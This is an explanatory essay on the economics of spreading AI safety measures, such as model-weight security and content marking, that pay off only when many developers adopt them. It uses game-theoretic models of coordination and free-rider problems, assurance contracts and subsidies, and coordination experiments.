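# AI safety measures that work only when many adopt them: gradual uptake or coordinated adoption

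## Why some safety measures pay off only when many adopt them

An AI safety measure is a step a developer takes to reduce the risk of harm from its systems, such as testing a model before release or securing the computers that store it. Many measures work even if no other developer adopts them. Others do little until most or all developers adopt them, and until then early adopters bear burdens that their rivals avoid. The question of how to spread such measures is older than AI, and economists have studied it in cases as varied as hockey helmets, whaling limits and airline security.

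One example from AI is securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and if several companies hold models of similar ability, a thief only needs to steal from the one with the weakest security. Marking AI-generated content also depends on wide adoption, because the lack of a mark on a picture is weak evidence that it is real while popular image generators still leave their output unmarked. Similarly, a company that slows its development so that safety research can catch up gains the world little time if its rivals continue at full speed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry applies them.

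All of these have the same underlying cause. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, points out that the company that takes a safety measure bears its cost, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others.

People can put off adopting a safety measure even when everybody agrees on what would be best. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a magazine report on why professional hockey players didn't wear helmets, written after a stick injured the brain of one player, Teddy Green. A helmet protects its wearer even when nobody else has one, but many players believed that wearing one would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but "I don't—because the other guys don't." He said nobody would mind if the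 league made everyone wear one. Another, Don Awrey, was so shaken by the injury that he announced he would wear a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that he still played without one.

### What early adopters pay

*Early-adopter cost* is what an adopter loses, compared with rivals who have not adopted, before the shared benefit arrives. The adopter spends money on security staff, hardware and computing time for tests. Adoption can also cause delay, which is perhaps what companies in a fast-moving field fear most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research institute's analysis of the company's safety policy, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. A measure can also make the product weaker, because a model that refuses more requests, or that fewer people may use, is worth less to buyers. Customers may then leave for a rival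 whose product has no such limits. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its own safety rules, it warned that stronger protections might slow innovation and put capabilities within reach of fewer people. Finally, a developer that publishes its test results or reports its accidents gives competitors and critics information that other companies keep private.

Some of these burdens shrink as a measure spreads, and others don't. Spending on guards stays the same however many others adopt the measure. Delay, lost customers and a weaker product hurt largely because some rival offers a better product sooner, so much of that loss disappears once rivals adopt the measure too, just as a helmet that slows every player equally gives nobody an edge. Two measures that burden the first adopter equally can therefore burden the tenth very differently.

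Some measures benefit the adopter, wholly or in part, even if nobody else adopts them. A company that secures its weights also protects an expensive asset from competitors. If that protection alone is worth the price, the company will pay for it whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that negotiating an international agreement on a measure wastes time if organisations can carry it out effectively on their own.

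### Ways to spread a measure

Under *gradual uptake*, each actor adopts when it chooses, with no agreement on timing. Under *cohort adoption*, a group agrees to adopt together, and further groups may follow. A *shared date* is a day on which all participants switch at once, which engineers call a flag day. A *mandate* is a rule, usually a law, that obliges actors to adopt. In practice, people combine these approaches. Most laws set a date, and a cohort may go first in the hope that the remaining actors will adopt gradually. Unless everyone switches on the same day, there will be *partial adoption*, a period or lasting state in which only some actors have adopted.

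Two other devices can substitute for a law or help prepare for one. A *conditional commitment* is a promise to adopt a measure only if named others, or enough others, do too, so that nobody who makes it risks adopting alone. A *gatekeeper* is an actor, such as a browser maker or a large platform, that can make others adopt a measure by refusing to deal with those who have not.

Whether gradual uptake or coordinated adoption suits a safety measure depends on who benefits while only some have adopted it.

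### Ten developers and one measure

Suppose ten identical developers each decide whether to adopt a measure that costs an adopter 4 per period. If nobody adopts, each gets 0. If all ten adopt, each has a net gain of 5. The three versions below share these two outcomes and differ only in what developers gain when some, but not all, adopt. Each cell of the table gives the net gain per period for an adopter, then for a non-adopter.

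| Number of adopters | Version A: adopters benefit from each other | Version B: everyone benefits from each adopter | Version C: benefit only when all ten adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | −4 / 0 | −4 / +1 | −4 / 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / +5 | −4 / 0 |
| 6 | +1 / 0 | +1 / +6 | −4 / 0 |
| 9 | +4 / 0 | +4 / +9 | −4 / 0 |
| 10 | +5 / – | +5 / – | +5 / – |

**Version A.** Each adopter gains 1 for every other adopter, and outsiders gain nothing. An example would be a pool, open only to contributors, in which developers exchange warnings about attacks on their models. The first to join finds the pool empty and loses 4. With two members, each loses 3, and the fifth to join breaks even.

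If one developer joins per period, the members together lose 4, 6, 6 and 4 in the first four periods, a total of 20, and break even in the fifth. The first developer bears half of that loss. It is down 10 after four periods and recovers the money only at the end of the ninth, if the others keep joining. If five developers join on the same day, none of them loses anything.

The economists Heal and Kunreuther (2010) used an almost identical game, in which each of ten agents chooses between a sure payoff of 4 and a payoff equal to the number of others who have joined. Five is the *critical mass*, the number of adopters at which the next actor benefits from adopting without outside help. Any five of these agents also form a *tipping set*, a smallest group whose joint adoption makes it worthwhile for everyone else to follow. To test whether a group is a tipping set, Heal and Kunreuther fix its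 members' choice at "adopt" and check whether any outcome short of full adoption could still be stable. With four members, adoption could stop there because a fifth agent would gain nothing by joining, but with five it would continue until everyone had joined. The distinction between the terms matters when actors differ, because a tipping set specifies which actors must adopt and not just how many.

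A private benefit makes a surprisingly large difference. If the measure is worth 2 to each adopter regardless of what the others do, the net cost falls from 4 to 2, the critical mass from five to three, and the loss under one-by-one entry from 20 to 4.

**Version B.** Every developer, adopter or not, now gains 1 for each other adopter. A lower risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry would be a benefit of this kind. The adopter's column in the table is the same as in version A, so the different result comes from the outsider's column. If a developer's nine rivals have all adopted, joining them brings it 5 and staying out brings it 9. If no rival has adopted, joining brings −4 and staying out brings 0. Staying out is better by 4 however many rivals adopt, so all ten stay out and get 0, though each would get 5 if they all adopted.

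Partial adoption benefits the group in this version. Each new adopter, starting with the first, loses 4 and gives 1 to each of the nine others, so the ten together gain 5. Adoption stalls because adopting always leaves the adopter itself 4 worse off. The same problem arises even when all the adopters come out ahead. Schelling looked for the smallest coalition whose members gain even if nobody else cooperates, which here is six. Each of the six gains 1, while each of the four outsiders gains 6 without adopting. Any member could leave and get 5 instead of 1.

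**Version C.** Each adopter gains 9 per period once all ten have adopted, and nothing before. If developers adopt one at a time, the group loses 4 in the first period, 8 in the second, and so on up to 36 in the ninth, or 180 in all. The first developer loses 36 before it gains anything. From the tenth period on, the group gains 50 per period, so it needs four periods of full adoption to recover its loss. The critical mass is nine, so a developer gains by adopting only when the other nine already have.

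### The rollout that fits each version

In version A, the only difficulty is getting started. If five developers adopt the measure together, the rest can follow gradually, because the sixth gains by joining and no adopter wants to leave. A government or foundation could get the same result by covering the early adopters' loss of 20. A shared adoption date would also work without enforcement, provided each developer expects the others to keep it.

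Setting the same date would achieve nothing in version B, because each developer would do best by staying out while the other nine switched. A mandate solves this if someone can enforce it. A conditional commitment can also solve it, depending on its terms. If the promise binds only when all ten sign, and the other nine sign, the last developer gets 5 by signing and 0 by refusing, since refusal makes the arrangement fall through. If the promise binds as soon as six have signed, a seventh developer would get 2 by signing and 6 by staying out, so adoption stalls at six.

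In Version C, the measure pays off only when all ten developers adopt it. Until then, a group of five adopters loses 20 per period, and a group of nine loses 36. This version therefore suits a shared adoption date or a mandate that covers all ten. Developers have no incentive to free-ride, because one that holds out forfeits its own gain along with everyone else's. But if one developer runs late, or values the shared benefit at less than the 4 it has to pay, the other nine each go from +5 to −4. They would have good reason to pay the holdout to join, since their combined gain of 45 is at stake.

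### Telling the problems apart

Version A is a *coordination problem*, in which each actor gains by adopting if enough others do and loses otherwise. Version B is a *free-rider problem*, in which each actor does best by not adopting, whatever the others do, even though all would gain if all adopted. Schelling thought this was the important distinction. In a coordination problem, the better outcome sustains itself once people have reached it, or even once they confidently expect it. In a free-rider problem, the better outcome requires coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

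Version C is the extreme case of a *weakest-link measure*, one whose benefit depends on the least protected actor. The term describes how separate efforts combine, not what each actor wants to do. Blomquist and colleagues contrast weakest-link goods with those that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, as the benefits in versions A and B do, and with those that need only one success, such as the discovery of a better safety technique that all can then use. Version C's incentives also make it a coordination problem, because each actor gains by adopting if enough others do, which here means all of them.

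*Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) shows that when the risk to each agent depends on the choices of all the others, every agent may spend too little on security because it expects the others to do the same. This seems to describe the security of model weights fairly well as long as several companies hold models of about equal strength. It fits less well when one company is far ahead, because a thief cannot get an equally strong model from anyone else, so the leader's security does some good by itself.

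The class a measure belongs to can depend on a single number. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, found this for the decision to hold back from a dangerous technology, AI that designs its own, better successor, which then does the same. Two players each decide whether to start. Starting brings the starter a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start and the damage adds up, each ends with 1 − 2*r*. At *r* = 3/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both then end with −1/2, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This free-rider problem arises for any *r* between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both players gain from going ahead. Above 1, a player that starts hurts itself more than it helps itself, so no agreement is necessary.

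The incentives change if the damage does not add up, because the technology is either ruinous or harmless no matter how many people start it. Take *r* = 3/2. If the other player holds back, a player does better to hold back too, for a payoff of 0 rather than −1/2. If the other goes ahead, a player does better to go ahead too, for −1/2 rather than −3/2. This is a coordination problem, which Conitzer illustrates with two tenants of a house that may be highly flammable. If one tenant lights candles, a flammable house will burn down anyway, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. Leaving the candles unlit seems the natural choice for both, and Conitzer's best guess at why they would light them is habit, because they have always lit small candles and carry on when only large ones are for sale. Conitzer expects AI to fall somewhere between this case and the one in which damage adds up.

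*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related result by modeling two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. The further the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, the more likely a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium, or pattern that neither firm would want to depart from on its own, is racing. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is a restrained pace. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Companies that disagree about the size of the danger will therefore also disagree about what kind of problem they face, and may disagree about whether a given arrangement is sufficient.

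The ten-developer example also assumes that everyone can see who has adopted. Schelling made the same assumption for most of his analysis, but warned that it describes a special case, often an especially easy one. Anyone can see whether a car has snow tyres, but much of what AI companies do about safety is hard for others to see, as a vaccination is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a restrained pace is harder to sustain if each firm's internal progress stays hidden until deployment, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

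## What economic theory predicts about who should move first

In version A of the ten-developer example, adopting costs 4 per period and each adopter gains 1 for every other adopter. All ten developers want the measure to spread, but none wants to adopt first. Economists know this situation best from technical standards, where a firm that switches too early to a new plug, file format or network has nobody to connect with. Their models predict fairly precisely who should move first, but the predictions depend heavily on what each firm knows about the others.

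### Waiting for someone else to start

The easiest case is when the developers decide one after another, see every earlier decision, and know that all ten would gain from full adoption. The tenth developer will adopt if the other nine have, because it then gains 5. The ninth can predict this, so it adopts if the previous eight have. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier developer, so the first adopts because it expects the rest to follow. If backward induction worked reliably, an industry with common interests would always reach full adoption without an agreement, a subsidy or a law.

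Two firms might well reason their way to adoption like this, but ten probably wouldn't, because too many would have to follow in turn. Once five developers have adopted, the sixth gains by joining even if nobody comes after it, so the later developers can be expected to join. But the second, third and fourth would each lose money if the next developer refused, and the fifth would only break even. Suppose each of these four follows with the same probability, the first refusal ends adoption for good, and only the final outcome counts. The first developer then comes out ahead on average only if that probability is above roughly 77%.

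A cruder calculation applies if the first mover expects either everyone or no one to follow. It gains 5 if everyone follows, which has probability *p*, and loses 4 if no one does, so it should adopt only if 5*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 4/9.

Even that threshold is too low if the developer can wait to see what its rival does. Suppose each of two developers gains 5 if both adopt and loses 4 if it adopts alone. Neither knows what kind of rival it faces. There is a 30% chance that the rival is keen and will adopt whatever happens, a 30% chance that it has the same mixed interests, and a 40% chance that it will never adopt. A developer that goes first has a 60% chance that its rival also adopts, well above 4/9, and an expected gain of 5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = 1.4. But waiting has an expected gain of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, because a keen rival will adopt anyway and the developer can then join it without risk.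 So the developer waits, and if its rival has the same interests and makes the same calculation, neither ever adopts, although both would have gained. Economists working on standards in the 1980s found that this kind of uncertainty can keep a whole industry on an inferior standard.

Talking helps when both developers have mixed interests, since each has good reason to say so. It helps less if some developers never intend to adopt, because they may pretend to be interested so that a rival adopts alone and becomes a weaker competitor.

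Firms may fail to coordinate on a better standard even if they set a shared date so that nobody has to go first. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005) found in *Adoption of standards under uncertainty* that if firms cannot control exactly when they will be ready, even a tiny amount of randomness in the timing can make coordination impossible.

Version C, in which nobody benefits until all ten developers have adopted, shows how this happens. All ten aim to finish on the same day, but each may accidentally finish slightly early or late. A developer that secretly aims for one day later saves a day's cost, at a rate of 4 per period, unless it finishes last, in which case it delays everyone and forgoes a day's gain, at a rate of 5. Keeping to the date is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of finishing last is at least 4/9, and among ten equal developers that chance is 1/10. Each aims a little later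 than the others, and the date keeps slipping. Two developers could keep such a date because each has a 1/2 chance of finishing last, but three could not because each would have only a 1/3 chance.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz derive a similar general test. They calculate a "support ratio" for each firm from that firm's characteristics alone, and show that when firms are patient enough, a standard is viable if the ratios add up to less than one.

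Version A narrowly avoids this problem. A developer that finishes at a random place in the order finds that, on average, 4.5 others have already adopted, slightly more than the 4 it needs, so it would rather be early than late. In version C, the date needs enforcement even though no developer wants to free-ride. A lateness penalty of more than 3.1 per period would be enough to keep developers to it.

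### Negotiating first or acting first

Developers may also agree that they need a common measure but disagree about which one, perhaps because each has already built its own test for dangerous capabilities. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares three ways of settling such a dispute. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, each firm may commit to its own version without consulting the other, hoping the other will follow. In a hybrid, firms negotiate but can also act alone.

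They found that the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, explain the difference by comparing the committee to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until one gives way. They compare the market to a game of grabbing a dollar, in which the first to reach for it wins but both lose if they reach at the same time.

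In a simplified example that shows the trade-off, a firm gets 3 if both settle on its version, 2 if both settle on the rival's, and nothing if they commit to different versions. Each round of delay cuts the value of a settlement by a tenth. In the committee, if both firms give way in the same round, they toss a coin. The table gives the results when both firms play the equilibrium strategy, which involves some randomness in each case.

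| | Market | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Chance of ending with two incompatible versions | 26% | 0% |
| Expected value to each firm | 1.75 | 2.09 |

The committee does better because a member can always secure at least 2 by giving way at once, while a firm in the market has no such guarantee. In this example, the committee's advantage grows when delay is more damaging. If each round of delay halves the value of a settlement, committee members give way sooner, and each can expect 2.31, against 1.39 in the market. But these figures include only the firms' own losses. If the public is exposed to danger while the firms talk, a slow committee does more harm than its members have reason to consider.

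According to Farrell and Saloner, a committee works better if firms can also act alone during the negotiations. The more coordination matters relative to the firms' disagreement, the more this hybrid resembles a pure committee. Farrell and Simcoe see the hybrid as combining the market's speed with the committee's protection against a split. For AI companies, this would mean that a developer could adopt the test it prefers before an industry body finishes negotiating, provided the body keeps meeting.

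It is less clear how well this applies to more than two firms. When there are two, either can end the dispute by giving way. If ten firms need near-unanimity, one firm giving way may not end the dispute, so each has less reason to do it. Farrell and Simcoe report that people who work on standards see delay as a major problem. They discuss letting a neutral outsider break the deadlock as one remedy. In one of their models, this often works better than letting the talks continue, even if the outsider is poorly informed. They warn that there is little systematic evidence on how the different routes compare in practice.

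### Which developers to recruit first

In version A, all ten developers are alike, so any five form a tipping set. When developers differ, it matters a great deal which ones adopt first.

Heal and Kunreuther give an example in which each agent's payoff from joining is still the number of other members, but the amount given up to join rises from 0.91 for agent 1 to 1.82 for agent 2, and so on up to 9.1 for agent 10. If agent 10 joins, agent 1 gets 1 by joining and gives up only 0.91, so it joins too. Agent 2 then gets 2 by joining and gives up 1.82, so it also joins, and the process continues until all ten have joined. No other single agent can start this process. Agent 10 can also reverse it by leaving. Agent 9 then gets only 8 by staying but 8.19 by leaving, so it leaves, and the rest follow.

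Agent 10 is also the only one that loses from full adoption, since it gets 9 instead of 9.1. The actor that could get everyone else to adopt may therefore have the least reason to adopt itself. A payment of slightly more than 0.1 per period would keep agent 10 from leaving once the others had joined.

More generally, suppose each agent's adoption benefits all the others equally, but the size of this benefit can differ from one adopter to another. The smallest tipping set then consists of the agents whose adoption benefits the others most. A coalition of volunteers may therefore fail to tip the rest, because the AI companies most eager to adopt a safety measure may not be the ones whose adoption would change their rivals' incentives.

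Heal and Kunreuther worked through a more realistic case in their earlier paper on airline security. An airline that screens its own bags is still exposed to bombs in bags transferred from other airlines. In their example, two airlines each have a 10% chance of passing a bomb to any given rival, and a third has a 30% chance. They exaggerated the numbers to make the arithmetic easy. An explosion costs 1,000. Screening costs the first two airlines 85 each and the third 200.

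If no other airline screens, screening is worth 63 to each of the first two airlines, so they don't do it. If a regulator makes the third airline screen, the value to each of the others rises to at least 90, and both start screening voluntarily. The expected cost to each of the first two falls from 433 to 85, and the third airline's falls from 352 to 200. The first two would gain enough to pay the third to go first. By Heal and Kunreuther's formula, persuading the third airline would cost 38, compared with 82 to persuade all three separately. They also prove that the cheapest group to persuade never includes an unnecessary member.

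Tipping works only if each adoption makes the next one more attractive. In the airline example this happens because a plane can be destroyed only once, so an airline gains less from screening its own bags when other airlines are likely to transfer a bomb to it. If the damage from separate bombs added up, screening would be worth the same whatever the other airlines did, and no group could tip the rest. Conitzer's analysis of dangerous AI depends on the same distinction between damage that adds up and damage that doesn't.

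Some protections become less attractive as they spread. A person surrounded by vaccinated people has less to gain from a fully effective vaccine, and a firm that can learn from its rivals' research has less reason to do its own. Heal and Kunreuther show that tipping is impossible in both cases. AI safety research that everyone can read seems to work the same way, so a few companies publishing their work may lead the others to do less.

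Securing model weights looks more promising. Heal and Kunreuther note that terrorists and burglars turn to less protected targets when others improve their defences, which gives those who lag behind a stronger reason to catch up. Thieves seeking model weights would presumably do the same.

Heal and Kunreuther argue in *Tipping Climate Negotiations* that a subset of countries might be able to tip the rest into cutting emissions, as an alternative to negotiating one global agreement. That depends on whether cuts by some countries make cuts more attractive to others, for example by making clean technology cheaper. If the others only benefit from a cooler climate, as in version B, the early cuts give them no added reason to make their own.

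### Paying the first adopters

A sponsor could get all ten developers in version A to adopt, whatever each expects the others to do, by paying each one the 4 it would lose by adopting alone. This would cost 40 in total. The economists Ilya Segal and Eyal Winter each studied how to design such payments and found that it can be cheaper to offer identical agents different amounts.

In version A, the sponsor offers the first developer 4, which is enough to make that developer willing to adopt even if nobody else does. The second developer knows this and expects to lose at most 3, so an offer of 3 is enough. The third needs 2 and the fourth needs 1. The fifth expects to break even at worst, and the remaining five gain by joining. The total is 10, plus a token amount to break ties. If one developer joins per period, early adopters lose a total of 20. The sponsor needs only half that amount here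 because everyone can adopt at once.

The scheme depends on setting the first payment correctly. If adopting actually costs 5, the first developer will reject an offer of 4, and the others then can't count on anyone else having adopted. Developers that receive nothing may also resent bearing the same cost as a rival that got 4, and may hold out for a place in the order that comes with a larger payment.

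A guarantee could be cheaper still. The sponsor promises to cover an adopter's losses if too few others adopt. Adopting is then safe, and if everyone adopts, the sponsor pays nothing. If the rollout stalls, the sponsor pays at most 6 per period, the combined loss when only two or three have adopted. But the guarantee only works if potential adopters believe the sponsor will pay.

*Building a Sovereign Benchmark* (Dong and Wu, 2026) examines whether a temporary subsidy can permanently increase the use of government bonds as collateral. Banks and dealers pay a recurring cost to be set up to use the bonds this way, and the benefit to each grows with the number of other users. If the bonds are good enough, widespread use can sustain itself, but a network that starts below a critical mass shrinks to nothing. A subsidy can push the network past that point, and the government can then withdraw the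 subsidy.

Dong and Wu study a subsidy that grows with the size of the network, to reward each adopter for the benefit it brings to others. In version A, this would double the gain from each fellow adopter from 1 to 2 and cut the critical mass from five to three. It would do nothing for the first adopter, which has no fellow adopters, so a sponsor would still have to recruit the first few in some other way. Dong and Wu cite some real-world evidence that a temporary push can have a lasting effect, from a cash shortage in India that permanently raised the use of electronic payments.

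They also show that a network can sustain itself and still be fragile. In their model, institutions reconsider from time to time and occasionally make the less profitable choice. Over a very long period, such accidents can move the system from one outcome to the other, and it spends most of its time at whichever is harder to leave. In version A, full adoption can sustain itself at any cost below 9 per period, but it is the harder outcome to leave only at costs below 4.5. At a cost of 6, seven developers would have to join together to start adoption, and the departure of four would be enough to undo it. A sponsor in that position should probably keep some money in reserve. In large populations, accidents on this scale are so rare that the system usually stays at whichever outcome it reached first. They would be much more likely with only a handful of AI companies.

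*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) describes a different way that adoption can stall. Doctors receive an AI tool, such as one that writes up consultations, and can reject it, use it superficially, or reorganise their work around it. Ercole calls superficial use "partial adoption", even when every doctor uses the tool this way. Superficial use saves a doctor time immediately. Reorganising is disruptive, and its larger benefits appear only when enough colleagues do it too.

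In Ercole's model, a doctor does better by reorganising than by superficial use if their share of the collective benefit exceeds the extra cost plus the immediate benefit they give up. Suppose superficial use brings a benefit of 2 at a cost of 1, and reorganising brings an immediate benefit of 1 at a cost of 4. The share must then exceed 3 + 1 = 4. If it reaches 6 once everybody reorganises, each doctor gets a net benefit of 3, compared with 1 from superficial use. Universal superficial use and universal reorganisation are both stable, because doctors copy colleagues who do well and a few who reorganise early do worse than the rest.

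The AI equivalent might be a safety policy that a company publishes to improve its reputation but never allows to delay a release. The company gets the reputational benefit immediately and has no further reason to accept delays. Counting published policies would then overstate how many companies had adopted the real measure.

Ercole recommends concentrating subsidies on a group large enough to start the change instead of spreading them over everyone, which fits the payments of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Hospitals should also establish that they will share the gains before they ask doctors to reorganise, since doctors who expect to be cheated won't do it. In the model, if enough doctors reorganise, even for a while, the cost of reorganising falls permanently, so a failed attempt can still make later ones easier. This result assumes that the old ways of working, once forgotten, don't come back. It may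 not apply to AI safety, because a company can drop a safety procedure much more easily than a clinic can rebuild its old booking system.

### Promises that bind only if others join

A conditional commitment can protect early adopters without a sponsor. Economists call the formal version an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign by a deadline. Many crowdfunding campaigns work this way.

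In version A, the lowest safe target is five signatures. If fewer than five developers sign, nobody has to do anything. If exactly five sign, each breaks even, and each signer gains 1 for every further signature, so a developer can't lose by signing. With a target of three, each of the three signers would lose 2 per period until others joined. A target of eight would also be safe, but three reluctant developers could block it for everyone.

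The contract can still fail if each developer expects the others not to sign. Signing then does a developer no harm but brings it no benefit, so even a modest legal bill is reason enough not to sign. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays the signers if the target is missed. With a target of six signers and a payment of 1 to each, a developer that signs gets 1 if the contract fails and at least 1 if it succeeds, while one that refuses gets nothing either way unless it joins later. Signing is better whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the organiser pays nothing.

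Version B is harder because the smallest coalition that gains has six members, and outsiders do better than any of them. An ordinary coalition of that size breaks up because each member gains by leaving. An assurance contract with a target of six can prevent this, because if one member withdraws, the contract no longer binds the other five, and the member that left gets 0 instead of 1.

That gives the ten developers a combined gain of 30, out of a possible 50. But every developer would rather be one of the four outsiders, so each has a reason to delay signing and hope that six others will sign. This brings back the war of attrition.

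If the target is all ten developers, there are no outsiders, and signing is each developer's best choice if the other nine sign. Tabarrok's payment makes signing the best choice even if they don't, because a developer then gets 1 for having signed. But the contract fails if even one developer doesn't sign. If each has an independent 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign for some unrelated reason, this happens about 40% of the time, and the organiser has to pay everyone who did sign.

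Anthropic has made some of its safety commitments depend on what competitors do. In this framework, such a promise protects the company from acting alone, but it can't change much until rivals make matching promises.

### What makes cooperation between AI developers easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies. The authors, who were then at OpenAI, identified five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will do the same:

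- high trust between developers;
- large shared gains if they all cooperate;
- small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't;
- small gains for a company that fails to reciprocate;
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

The factors fit together in a simple sum. If trust is the probability *p* that the others will cooperate, a company should cooperate when

If the others all cooperate with probability *p* and otherwise all hold out, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* × (gain if all cooperate − gain from holding out while others cooperate) > (1 − *p*) × (loss from cooperating alone − loss if nobody cooperates).

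In version A this gives 5*p* > 4(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 4/9, or 44%, as before. Halving the loss from cooperating alone lowers the trust needed to 29%. In version B, holding out while the others cooperate yields 9, so the left-hand side is negative and no amount of trust is enough. Building trust between AI companies is therefore valuable for some measures but useless by itself for others.

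Shared losses lower the necessary level of trust only if a company that adopts alone escapes them. If each company loses 2 under universal failure and a lone adopter avoids that loss, the necessary level of trust again falls to 29%. If the lone adopter suffers the loss too, both losses on the right-hand side rise by 2, and the necessary level of trust is the same as it would be without the shared loss. A catastrophe that would harm everyone, including a lone adopter, therefore gives companies a strong reason to sign an all-or-nothing agreement but no extra reason to go first.

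Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make cooperation on safety more likely: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research and engineering problems, opening more of the development process to oversight, and strengthening incentives to meet safety standards. The first three would presumably work mainly by building trust, and the last by making it less profitable to hold out.

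They assume that being first to market is at least moderately valuable, but acknowledge that this may be wrong, since companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, early adopters of safety measures lose less from delay than AI companies fear.

Most of these models assume that developers know the payoffs, or at least the odds. An AI company can estimate what a month's delay would cost it, but will have much more trouble estimating what a rival's adoption is worth. As a result, one company may believe it is in version A and propose a start date, while another believes it is in version B and expects everyone to cheat.

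The models also usually assume that developers can see who has adopted. If developers can't verify each other's claims, a tipping set has to be larger. In version A, a developer expects to break even with four confirmed adopters, but it needs eight claims of adoption if it gives each one an even chance of being true. Assurance contracts have the same weakness, because somebody has to judge whether the signers have kept their promises.

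Finally, many of the models treat adoption as irreversible. That is roughly true of building a factory, but a developer can often reverse a safety policy. Being able to withdraw makes going first much less risky. A developer in version A could adopt for one period, lose 4, and withdraw if nobody followed. If the others following meant a gain of 5 in each of the next four periods, going first would be worthwhile with a 20% chance that they follow, instead of 44%. But the second developer has less reason to follow because it knows the first can withdraw.

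## What experiments show about growing a group of adopters

In version C of the ten-developer example, where nobody benefits until all ten have adopted, universal adoption and no adoption are both stable. Theory doesn't settle which one a real group will reach. Economists have tested this by paying students to play a similar game, called the minimum-effort or weakest-link game, and large groups almost always end up at the worst outcome. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber found that large groups can do much better if they start as a pair and grow slowly.

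### Why large groups fail

Each player in Weber's game picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for the time put into one section of a joint report. The payoff in dollars is

0.20 + 0.20 × the group's lowest choice − 0.10 × the player's own choice.

Each player earns $0.90 if everyone picks 7 and $0.30 if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 loses $0.30. Free-riding doesn't pay, because a player who drops to 6 while the others stay at 7 earns only $0.80.

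Coordination is difficult because no player knows what the others will do. Suppose a player expects each of the others to pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 instead of 1 earns the player 60 cents more if all the others pick 7, and 60 cents less if even one of them picks 1. Picking 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that they all pick 7 is above one half. In a pair, the player must be more than 50% sure that the other person will pick 7, but in a group of 12 whose members choose independently, the player must be about 94% sure of each of the other 11.

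Weber collected results from earlier experiments with variants of this game. The table gives the lowest choice in each group by the fifth period.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the decline in coordination happens when a group grows from two players to three. Groups that fell to the lowest level stayed there, however many rounds they played. If rival AI companies behaved like these students, six of them would be too many to settle on a demanding weakest-link measure without help.

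### From two players to twelve

Weber brought together 12 students at a time, mostly at Stanford, the University of California at Santa Cruz and Carnegie Mellon. In five control sessions, all 12 played together from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 each time.

In 12 other sessions, two students played alone for the first five or six periods. The others then joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. In nine of these sessions, the waiting students sat in the room and saw the group's lowest choice in every period. In the other three, they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing how the group had done.

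All but one of the pairs quickly settled on 7, and the other settled on 6. How the groups did as they grew depended on whether newcomers knew the group's history. Of the nine groups whose newcomers did, five held a minimum of 3 or more for at least two periods at full size, and three of these five reached 7. No control group got above 4. All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. In each of these three sessions, at least six of the ten newcomers opened with a number below 7, so the drop wasn't due to one nervous person.

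The next table shows each group's fourth period with 12 members. By then, some of the grown groups had nearly finished the experiment, and one of the three that had reached 7 had fallen to 4.

| | Began with 12 | Grown, newcomers saw the history | Grown, newcomers did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups whose lowest choice was above 1 | 1 of 5 (at 4) | 5 of 9 (two at 7, the others at 5, 4 and 3) | 0 of 3 |
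| Share of players choosing 7 | 5% | 30% | 0% |

The statistical support is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The advantage of growing with a known history is clearly significant if each student counts as a separate observation, but students in the same session influence one another, so it is safer to count each group once. Counted that way, Weber's one-tailed tests give a *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) of about 0.1 against the control groups and 0.07 against the groups with uninformed newcomers. Researchers usually require less than 0.05. The more persuasive evidence is probably that three groups of 12 held a minimum of 7, which no group of more than three people had managed in the earlier experiments.

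Groups were also most at risk when they grew. A group's lowest choice fell 34 times, and 24 of those drops came just as somebody joined. Members of one group noticed that the minimum dropped by 1 with each newcomer and began to lower their own choices in advance.

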